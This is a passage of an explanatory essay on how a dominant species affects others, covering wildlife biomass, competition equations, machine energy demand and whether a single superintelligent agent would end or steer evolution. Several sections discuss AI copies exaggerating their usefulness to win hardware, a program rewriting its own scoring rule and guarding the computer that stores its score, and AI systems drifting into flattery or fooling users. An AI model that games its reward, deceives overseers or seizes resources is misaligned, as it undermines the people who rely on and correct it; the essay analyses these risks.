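Of the 46,755 vertebrate species in the 2023 study, people hunt, fish or collect 14,663, only about 55% of them for food. Many of the rest become pets. Compared with 19 other predators over the same areas, humans used between five and 300 times as many species. A species counts as used even if people take few of its members, but human use threatens 39% of the species people use.

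Farming has changed the balance among mammals even more visibly. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes and humans about 390 million. Their institution, the Weizmann Institute of Science, puts all wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes and marine mammals at about 40 million.

The figure for wild land mammals is the least certain. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) explains that it rests on population counts for only about 6% of land species and a statistical model for the rest. Critics who multiplied local densities by the size of each species' range got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) answered that this method would give Australia 20 eastern grey kangaroos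 for every person. Researchers tend to study animals where they are common, so totals based on local densities are too high. Even 55 million tonnes would be less than a tenth of the weight of livestock.

In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). The total weight of wild mammals has since fallen by more than half, while that of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Besides taking the wild animals' share, people used fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops to raise the total weight of mammals that the planet could feed, and kept nearly all of the increase. Comparisons with the world before humans are less reliable because, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented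 sustainability policies*, the number of large animals at that time is poorly known.

### Why equality among people didn't help

People did all this without one person ruling the rest. A band of hunters could kill mammoths faster than the animals bred, even if nobody in the band could give orders.

Being dangerous protects the weaker side only if it can also organise or make agreements. A mammoth could kill a man, so by Hobbes's definition the two were in some sense equals, but mammoths gained nothing from this because they couldn't plan a campaign against hunters or promise to leave them alone in return for peace. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that people can't make covenants with animals because animals don't understand speech.

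Rivalry among people has often harmed animals. If ten boats share a fishery, a crew that leaves fish to breed mostly leaves them for the other nine boats. A single owner would get the whole benefit of catching fewer, so fish might do better under one dominant agent than among competing fleets.

But even a single owner may have a reason to kill a whole population of animals, as the mathematician Colin Clark showed in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973). Suppose a population of whales is worth $100 million and grows by 4% a year. The owner can take $4 million worth of whales every year forever. If he can cheaply catch them all and invest the money at 8%, he will get $8 million a year instead. Slow-breeding animals are in danger from any owner who values them only for the money they bring and has a faster-growing investment available. A superintelligent agent might have many such investments.

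People have sometimes held back from harming other species without being forced to. Svenning and colleagues report that since the 1960s the number of grey wolves in Europe has risen by more than 1,800%, and the numbers of beavers and European bison by more than 16,000%, as societies became more tolerant of them. This change came from human sympathy and laws, which is close to Hume's view that kindness is the only check on how people treat creatures that can't resist.

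### When does a stronger competitor eliminate a weaker one?

A dominant species can also destroy another without hunting it, by using what it needs. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations show when this happens:

growth of species 1 = r1 × N1 × (1 − (N1 + a × N2) / K1)

growth of species 2 = r2 × N2 × (1 − (N2 + b × N1) / K2)

N1 and N2 are the population sizes of the two species, and r1 and r2 are their growth rates when uncrowded. K1 and K2 are their carrying capacities, the population of each that the environment could support without the other. The coefficients a and b measure how much their needs overlap. If a is 0.5, two members of species 2 use as much of what species 1 needs as one member of species 1 does.

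Suppose K1 is 100, K2 is 200, a is 0.8 and b is 0.1. When species 2 reaches 200 members, it uses the same amount of resources as 160 members of species 1 would (0.8 × 200). The environment can support only 100 members of species 1, so species 1 dies out.

Now suppose a is 0.3 and everything else is the same. Species 2 uses only as much as 60 members of species 1 would, which leaves room for some to survive:

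N1 = (100 − 0.3 × 200) / (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 41

Species 2 settles at about 196. It competes just as strongly for what it needs in both cases, but species 1 survives in the second because the two species need different things. The overlap between species' needs therefore matters as much as one species' competitive superiority.

A small overlap may not protect species 1 for long if its competitor keeps growing. If a stays at 0.3 but K2 rises to 400, species 2 uses the same amount of shared resources as 120 members of species 1, and species 1 dies out. If species 2 instead doubled its numbers by using a resource that species 1 can't use, a would fall to about 0.15, and species 1 would stay near 41. The equations leave out hunting and pollution, so a species that survives in them could still disappear in reality.

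### What would machines take?

Machines need energy, land, water for cooling and somewhere to release heat. So far they use very little. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and projected about 945 by 2030. AI accounted for only part of the 2024 figure. If solar farms produce an average of 10 watts per square metre over day and night, powering every data centre in 2024 would have taken about 4,700 square kilometres, less than twice the area of Luxembourg.

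This changes if growth continues for long enough. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If machines raised this a hundredfold, the solar farms would need about 200 million square kilometres, more than the roughly 150 million square kilometres of land on Earth. Nuclear fusion would need much less land, but nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Spread over the planet, 2,000 terawatts is about 4 watts per square metre, which would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would reach that level in about 230 years if it grew by 2% a year, and in less than 50 if it grew by 10%.

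Pueyo says this waste heat would limit even a superintelligent economy, including one that used solar power beamed down from space. He expects energy to become the main constraint, because sufficiently advanced technology could use it to make up for most other shortages, for instance by recovering minerals scattered through the environment. However, today's computers rely on increasingly scarce elements, while living things consist mostly of common ones. The cost of the scarce elements could limit the number of machines.

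He then imagines an economy in which engineers can give machines the goals they intend and governments leave markets alone. Companies that reinvest most of their earnings outgrow the others, whether or not anyone wants this. Eventually they have no reason to pay dividends to people, and they pay wages only if human labour is still worth buying. Total income might be enormous, but people could go hungry if machines outbid them for the land and energy needed to produce food.

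Better technology doesn't necessarily help nature in this economy. A factory that halves the energy it needs for each product but triples its output uses 50% more energy. Economists call this a rebound effect, and Pueyo thinks an extreme one could disrupt ecosystems everywhere. He proposes "degrowth", a deliberate move to a smaller and more equal economy.

The companies in Pueyo's argument have to grow because they compete. A single agent with no rivals could stop growing without losing its position, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it would still need a reason to stop. If it wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, or to protect itself against ever less likely dangers, it would always have a use for more energy.

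### Would machines need a living planet?

The scientist James Lovelock was more hopeful. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would think thousands of times faster than people but would share our interest in keeping the planet cool. Plants and plankton help keep it cool by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, so he expected the machines to preserve living things, at least at first.

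This gives a machine a reason to preserve the cooling, but not necessarily the life that provides it. Reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere might take fewer resources. Even if the machine kept the forests and plankton, it wouldn't need elephants or people for this purpose. Its ideal climate also might not suit living things, since oxygen and damp air corrode metal, and computers are easier to cool in places where little can grow.

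Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article, offers another reason for hope. New forms of life often find new ways to live without taking over all the old ones. Bacteria survived the rise of animals, and some now live inside them. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so people might persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth alone. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, *a* would then be very small.

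Bacteria are a poor guide to what would happen to larger species, though. Bacteria are tiny, breed quickly and can live almost anywhere, whereas the animals that died out as humans spread were mostly large and bred slowly. Machines would also have to build their first rockets and factories on Earth, where the materials and power stations already are, so they might do most of their damage here before they could easily leave.

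New forms of life can also do harm through their waste. More than two billion years ago, microbes with no plans or hostility changed the atmosphere by releasing oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive. The fossil record is too poor to show how many kinds died out. Some descendants of the vulnerable microbes survive in mud and in animals' guts, where there is little oxygen.

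### How far the human example carries

Humans are the only species that became dominant mainly through intelligence, and one example can't establish a rule. The comparison between humans and a superintelligent machine is weakest for hunting, because a machine has no use for meat, and stronger for habitat loss. A farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against the animals in it, and a machine that covered the same land with solar panels would leave them just as little to live on.

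In some ways, machines could be more dangerous to other species than people have been. Humans depend on soil, insects and clean water, so they eventually suffer for some of the damage they do, but a machine might not. Humans also took tens of thousands of years to spread across the world, which gave some animals time to adapt. If machines expanded over a few decades, elephants, which can take more than ten years to start breeding, would have only two or three generations to adapt.

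The comparison also leaves out that developers can try to choose a machine's goals. An agent that valued wild animals could protect them better than any government does, by catching poachers and growing food on much less land. It would also need to value people, because an agent that cared only about wild species might see eight billion humans and their cattle as the main threat to those species.

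## Would evolution continue under a single dominant agent?

An agent that kept every species alive could still change how they evolved. Someone who says that a superintelligent agent would threaten evolution could mean any of three things:

- The agent itself would stop evolving.
- It would steer the evolution of everything else, as breeders do.
- It would end evolution by destroying living populations.

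Each of these could be true without the others.

### What natural selection needs

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. None of these requires genes, so programs can meet all three conditions, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems already do.

In 1970 George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, published a general equation for how selection changes a population. Its selection term is:

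change in average trait = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

Fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves. Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. It is the average, over all individuals, of each one's difference from the average trait multiplied by its difference from the average fitness.

Suppose three beetles have offspring exactly as long as themselves:

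| Length | Offspring | Distance from average length × distance from average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 1 | (−2) × (−1) = 2 |
| 12 mm | 2 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| 14 mm | 3 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

The covariance is 4/3, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2 gives an increase of about 0.67 mm. This matches the measured difference between the six offspring, which average about 12.67 mm, and their parents, which averaged 12 mm.

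In a population of one, the agent's trait and its reproductive success both equal the population average, so the covariance between them is zero. The covariance is also zero for a thousand identical copies of a program, so deleting half of them would not change the average trait.

Price's full equation has another term for changes between parent and offspring. A lone agent could change a great deal in a similar way, by redesigning itself, but this would not involve selection.

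### Would a lone agent stop changing?

Today's AI systems already change without reproducing. The biologist Paul Rainey (2026) calls this "persistence without descent" in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Developers retrain a system and keep whatever improved it, which resembles the idea, associated with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that parents pass on what they acquire during life. So an agent with no rivals and no varying copies would stop evolving by natural selection, but it could still become more capable.

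A single dominant agent might also stop doing anything. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, imagines a program that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. It gets 100 points for putting the tiles in order and loses a point for each move. If it could rewrite its own scoring rule, it could give itself an infinite score however the tiles were arranged, and it would have no reason to finish the puzzle. Menezes thinks a superintelligence would eventually get around any barrier people built to protect its scoring rule, and would then become inert.

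He expects an evolved superintelligence to behave differently, because idle agents in an evolving population die out and those that put their own persistence first survive. He adds that a designed system, before learning to rewrite its own goal, might start an evolving one. Better protection of the goal would give the designed system more time to do this, so he concludes that strong protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous.

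The argument depends on which rule the program uses to judge the rewrite. Rewriting is infinitely good under the new rule, but the program still has the original rule when it decides, and that rule scores rewriting −1 because it uses up a move and leaves the tiles out of order. A program that cared about the tiles would solve the puzzle instead. Menezes's conclusion fits a program that cares about the score itself, but even that program might not be harmless. If it wanted its high score to last, it would have a reason to guard the computer that stored the score.

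### How selection could return inside the agent

A dominant agent would probably run many copies of itself. If the copies learned from their own work, they would become different. Selection would begin again if they passed on what they had learned and some kinds got more hardware as a result.

Suppose one copy in a million exaggerates its usefulness, and this gets it 1% more hardware than the others each day. If its successors do the same, their share will grow by 1% a day relative to everyone else's, and they will run half of all the hardware in a little under four years.

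Cancer begins in much the same way, when some of an animal's cells multiply faster than their neighbours. Most cancers die with the animal, but Rainey points out that a few have escaped and now evolve as separate lineages. One spreads between dogs, another between Tasmanian devils, and several between clams and other shellfish.

The agent could guard against evolution by comparing its copies and correcting any that had changed. But identical copies would share every flaw and couldn't adapt to different jobs. Distance would also make correction harder, because a copy near the closest star beyond the Sun would wait more than eight years for an answer from Earth and could change a great deal in that time.

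Even if the agent decided which copies got hardware, it might not control what they became. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that design their successors. People choose which systems get computing power, at least at first, but the systems determine what their successors are like. An agent that let its copies design their own successors would be in the same position as those people.

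Competition between copies wouldn't necessarily make them aggressive. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a drive to dominate is typical of systems that had to compete for resources, whereas AI systems spread by pleasing their users and so tend to become flatterers. An agent that gave hardware to whichever copies it found most useful might also end up with flatterers.

Selection can also favour cooperation. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives the example of two foragers who share their food, so that both survive when only one of them finds any. If they never shared, both could starve, one after the other, as their luck changed. He argues that the same pressure would apply to AIs that met the conditions for evolution. The pressure would be weak among copies that never needed each other's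 help.

### Can people control the evolution of AI?

People already face a version of the agent's problem. In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

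Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think breeding could fail too. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that as systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour alone, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dangerous dog can bite only a few people, while a company can sell a flawed program to millions before anyone notices. Boudry also argues that a language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success doesn't affect how widely it spreads. This is less convincing if developers train the next model on answers that users liked, since those could include answers that fooled them.

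The two sides agree about AI that reproduces without supervision. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that evolutionary arms races rarely end in permanent victory.

Peaceful coexistence would still need the right conditions. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models human and AI populations that evolve together. In the model, an AI lineage that helps people reproduces less in the short term, so mutual benefit alone doesn't explain why selection would favour helpful systems. If people can't direct their support accurately enough to the systems that help them, selection favours no helpfulness at all. For example, if people repaired every damaged system, whether or not it had helped them, systems that put no resources into helping would spread faster.

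### Steering evolution as breeders do

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. By that standard, an agent would steer a species' evolution if it decided which members bred.

Selection continues even when someone takes control of it. If an agent let only the 10 mm beetle breed, and it had six offspring, the covariance would be −4 and the average length would fall by 2 mm. The same equation applies, but the agent now determines fitness.

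A dominant agent could control the evolution of elephants, which are few and breed slowly. Controlling bacteria would be far harder, since a single human body holds trillions of them. Even complete control of their surroundings might not stop them from evolving in unplanned ways. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put the same strain of *E. coli* into twelve flasks, and his laboratory then controlled their food, temperature and space. After about 31,500 generations, and without anyone choosing the trait, the bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, which *E. coli* normally can't do.

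Steering can also leave a species vulnerable to dangers the breeder didn't foresee. Until the 1950s most exported bananas were Gros Michel, a variety that growers multiplied from cuttings, so the plants were genetically almost identical. A soil fungus killed one plantation after another, and growers switched to the Cavendish, which they also grow from cuttings. Another strain of the fungus now kills Cavendish plants. A more capable breeder would foresee more dangers, but its mistakes would affect every species it controlled.

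### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

A dominant agent could steer the evolution of humans as well as other species. Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg suggested in 2025 that humans and AI might become a single "evolutionary individual", a unit that selection acts on as a whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cells of animals and plants.

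Rainey's 2026 paper considers two ways evolution could continue. AI systems might reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people, much as separate species do with each other. Or parents might pass AI systems on to their children. Rainey imagines a society that gives each child an AI derived from those their parents used, so that successful combinations of family and AI spread over the generations.

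A single AI that never reproduced could still change which people had children, for instance if institutions allowed only those who used it to have them. Humans would still evolve, but the AI would influence the direction. If everyone used exactly the same AI, families would differ only in their human members, so selection could not act on differences among machines.

Rainey warns that the parts of a new individual lose much of their independence. When two microbes merged into one cell, one became the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply energy and have lost most of their genes. Creating AI would not guarantee humans the controlling role.

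Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and timing is a serious problem. Ten human generations take about 250 years, while companies now replace their AI models within months. For selection to act on families and machines together, some features of the machines would have to pass from parents to children for centuries. He suggests that companies might evolve sooner. If a firm's routines and decisions were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system to start a similar firm with new staff, and competition would favour the firms that produced the most successful copies. People in those firms might keep their jobs only if they followed the AI's routines.

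### What would it take to end evolution?

To end evolution on Earth, an agent would have to kill nearly everything, including microbes that live kilometres down in rock. Killing many large animals wouldn't be enough. The mass extinction 66 million years ago killed most species, including all dinosaurs except birds, but the survivors evolved into thousands of new species.

An agent could still do lasting harm by leaving only a few members of each species. Small populations lose inherited variation by chance, even if every animal is healthy. If N animals breed at random and mutation adds nothing new, the share of the original genetic variation left after t generations is about:

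remaining variation = (1 − 1/(2N))^t

A population of 500 animals would keep about 90% of its genetic variation after a hundred generations, while a population of 50 would keep only about 37%. An agent that kept fifty elephants in a park would have saved the species, but natural selection would have much less variation to act on.

### A singleton as protection against harmful selection

Bostrom sees a danger in letting evolution run freely. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines minds that run on computers and copy themselves. These minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nobody was conscious any more. Or minds that enjoyed music, humour and love might lose out to minds that only worked.

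A small disadvantage would be enough to nearly eliminate minds that enjoy anything. Suppose minds that only work and minds that spend a tenth of their time on enjoyment start in equal numbers, and limited hardware keeps the total fixed. Because of the time spent on enjoyment, the second kind makes only nine copies for every ten that the first kind makes. After 50 rounds of copying, only about one mind in 200 would still enjoy anything.

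Bostrom argues that only a singleton, which could be a democratic world government, could stop selection from removing enjoyment, because anyone who held back alone would lose to those who didn't. A singleton could tax the minds that only work, so that they made nine copies, the same number as the minds that also enjoy things. The covariance between fitness and enjoyment would then be zero, and selection would no longer remove enjoyment. Müller and his co-authors similarly want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institution that announced their paper.

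Hanson is more worried about central control. He has argued that complex systems such as software and large organisations become rigid with age, and that competition then replaces them. Nothing would replace a decayed world government. He also thinks that a government determined to control evolution would have to stop people from settling around other stars, because it couldn't control them there.

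A superintelligent agent might avoid decay by testing new versions of itself against one another and keeping the best. This would bring selection back, but the agent would decide what counted as best, so the tests might never remove a fault in its judgement.

### Is undirected evolution valuable in itself?

The best argument that unplanned evolution is valuable in itself uses a case in which the effects are the same. In *Faking Nature* (1982), the philosopher Robert Elliot compared a restored landscape to a forged painting, which lacks the original's history however good the copy is. Suppose an agent replaced a wild forest overnight with an identical one of its own design. No animal would be worse off, so if this would be a loss, it would be because nobody had planned the old forest. An agent that steered all evolution would leave nothing unplanned in the living world.

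The opposite view is that only the effects on living beings matter, and the best argument for it is the harm that undirected evolution does to them. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, but in a stable population only about two of her offspring, on average, survive to breed. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, which the larvae then eat from within. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten of the people who caught it, so it probably favoured any natural resistance. Vaccination ended that selection, and hardly anyone regrets that it did.

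Someone who values undirected evolution can reply that ending smallpox involved a small loss, which the lives saved easily outweighed. The example therefore shows that human lives matter more than the process, but not that the process has no value. Elliot's comparison isn't decisive either, since people may object to the designed forest only because they doubt any copy would be perfect.

The two views differ most over an agent that steered evolution well. If it could prevent most of the suffering in nature without causing worse harm, people who care only about the effects should want it to. People who value the process would have to weigh that benefit against losing the last unplanned part of the living world.
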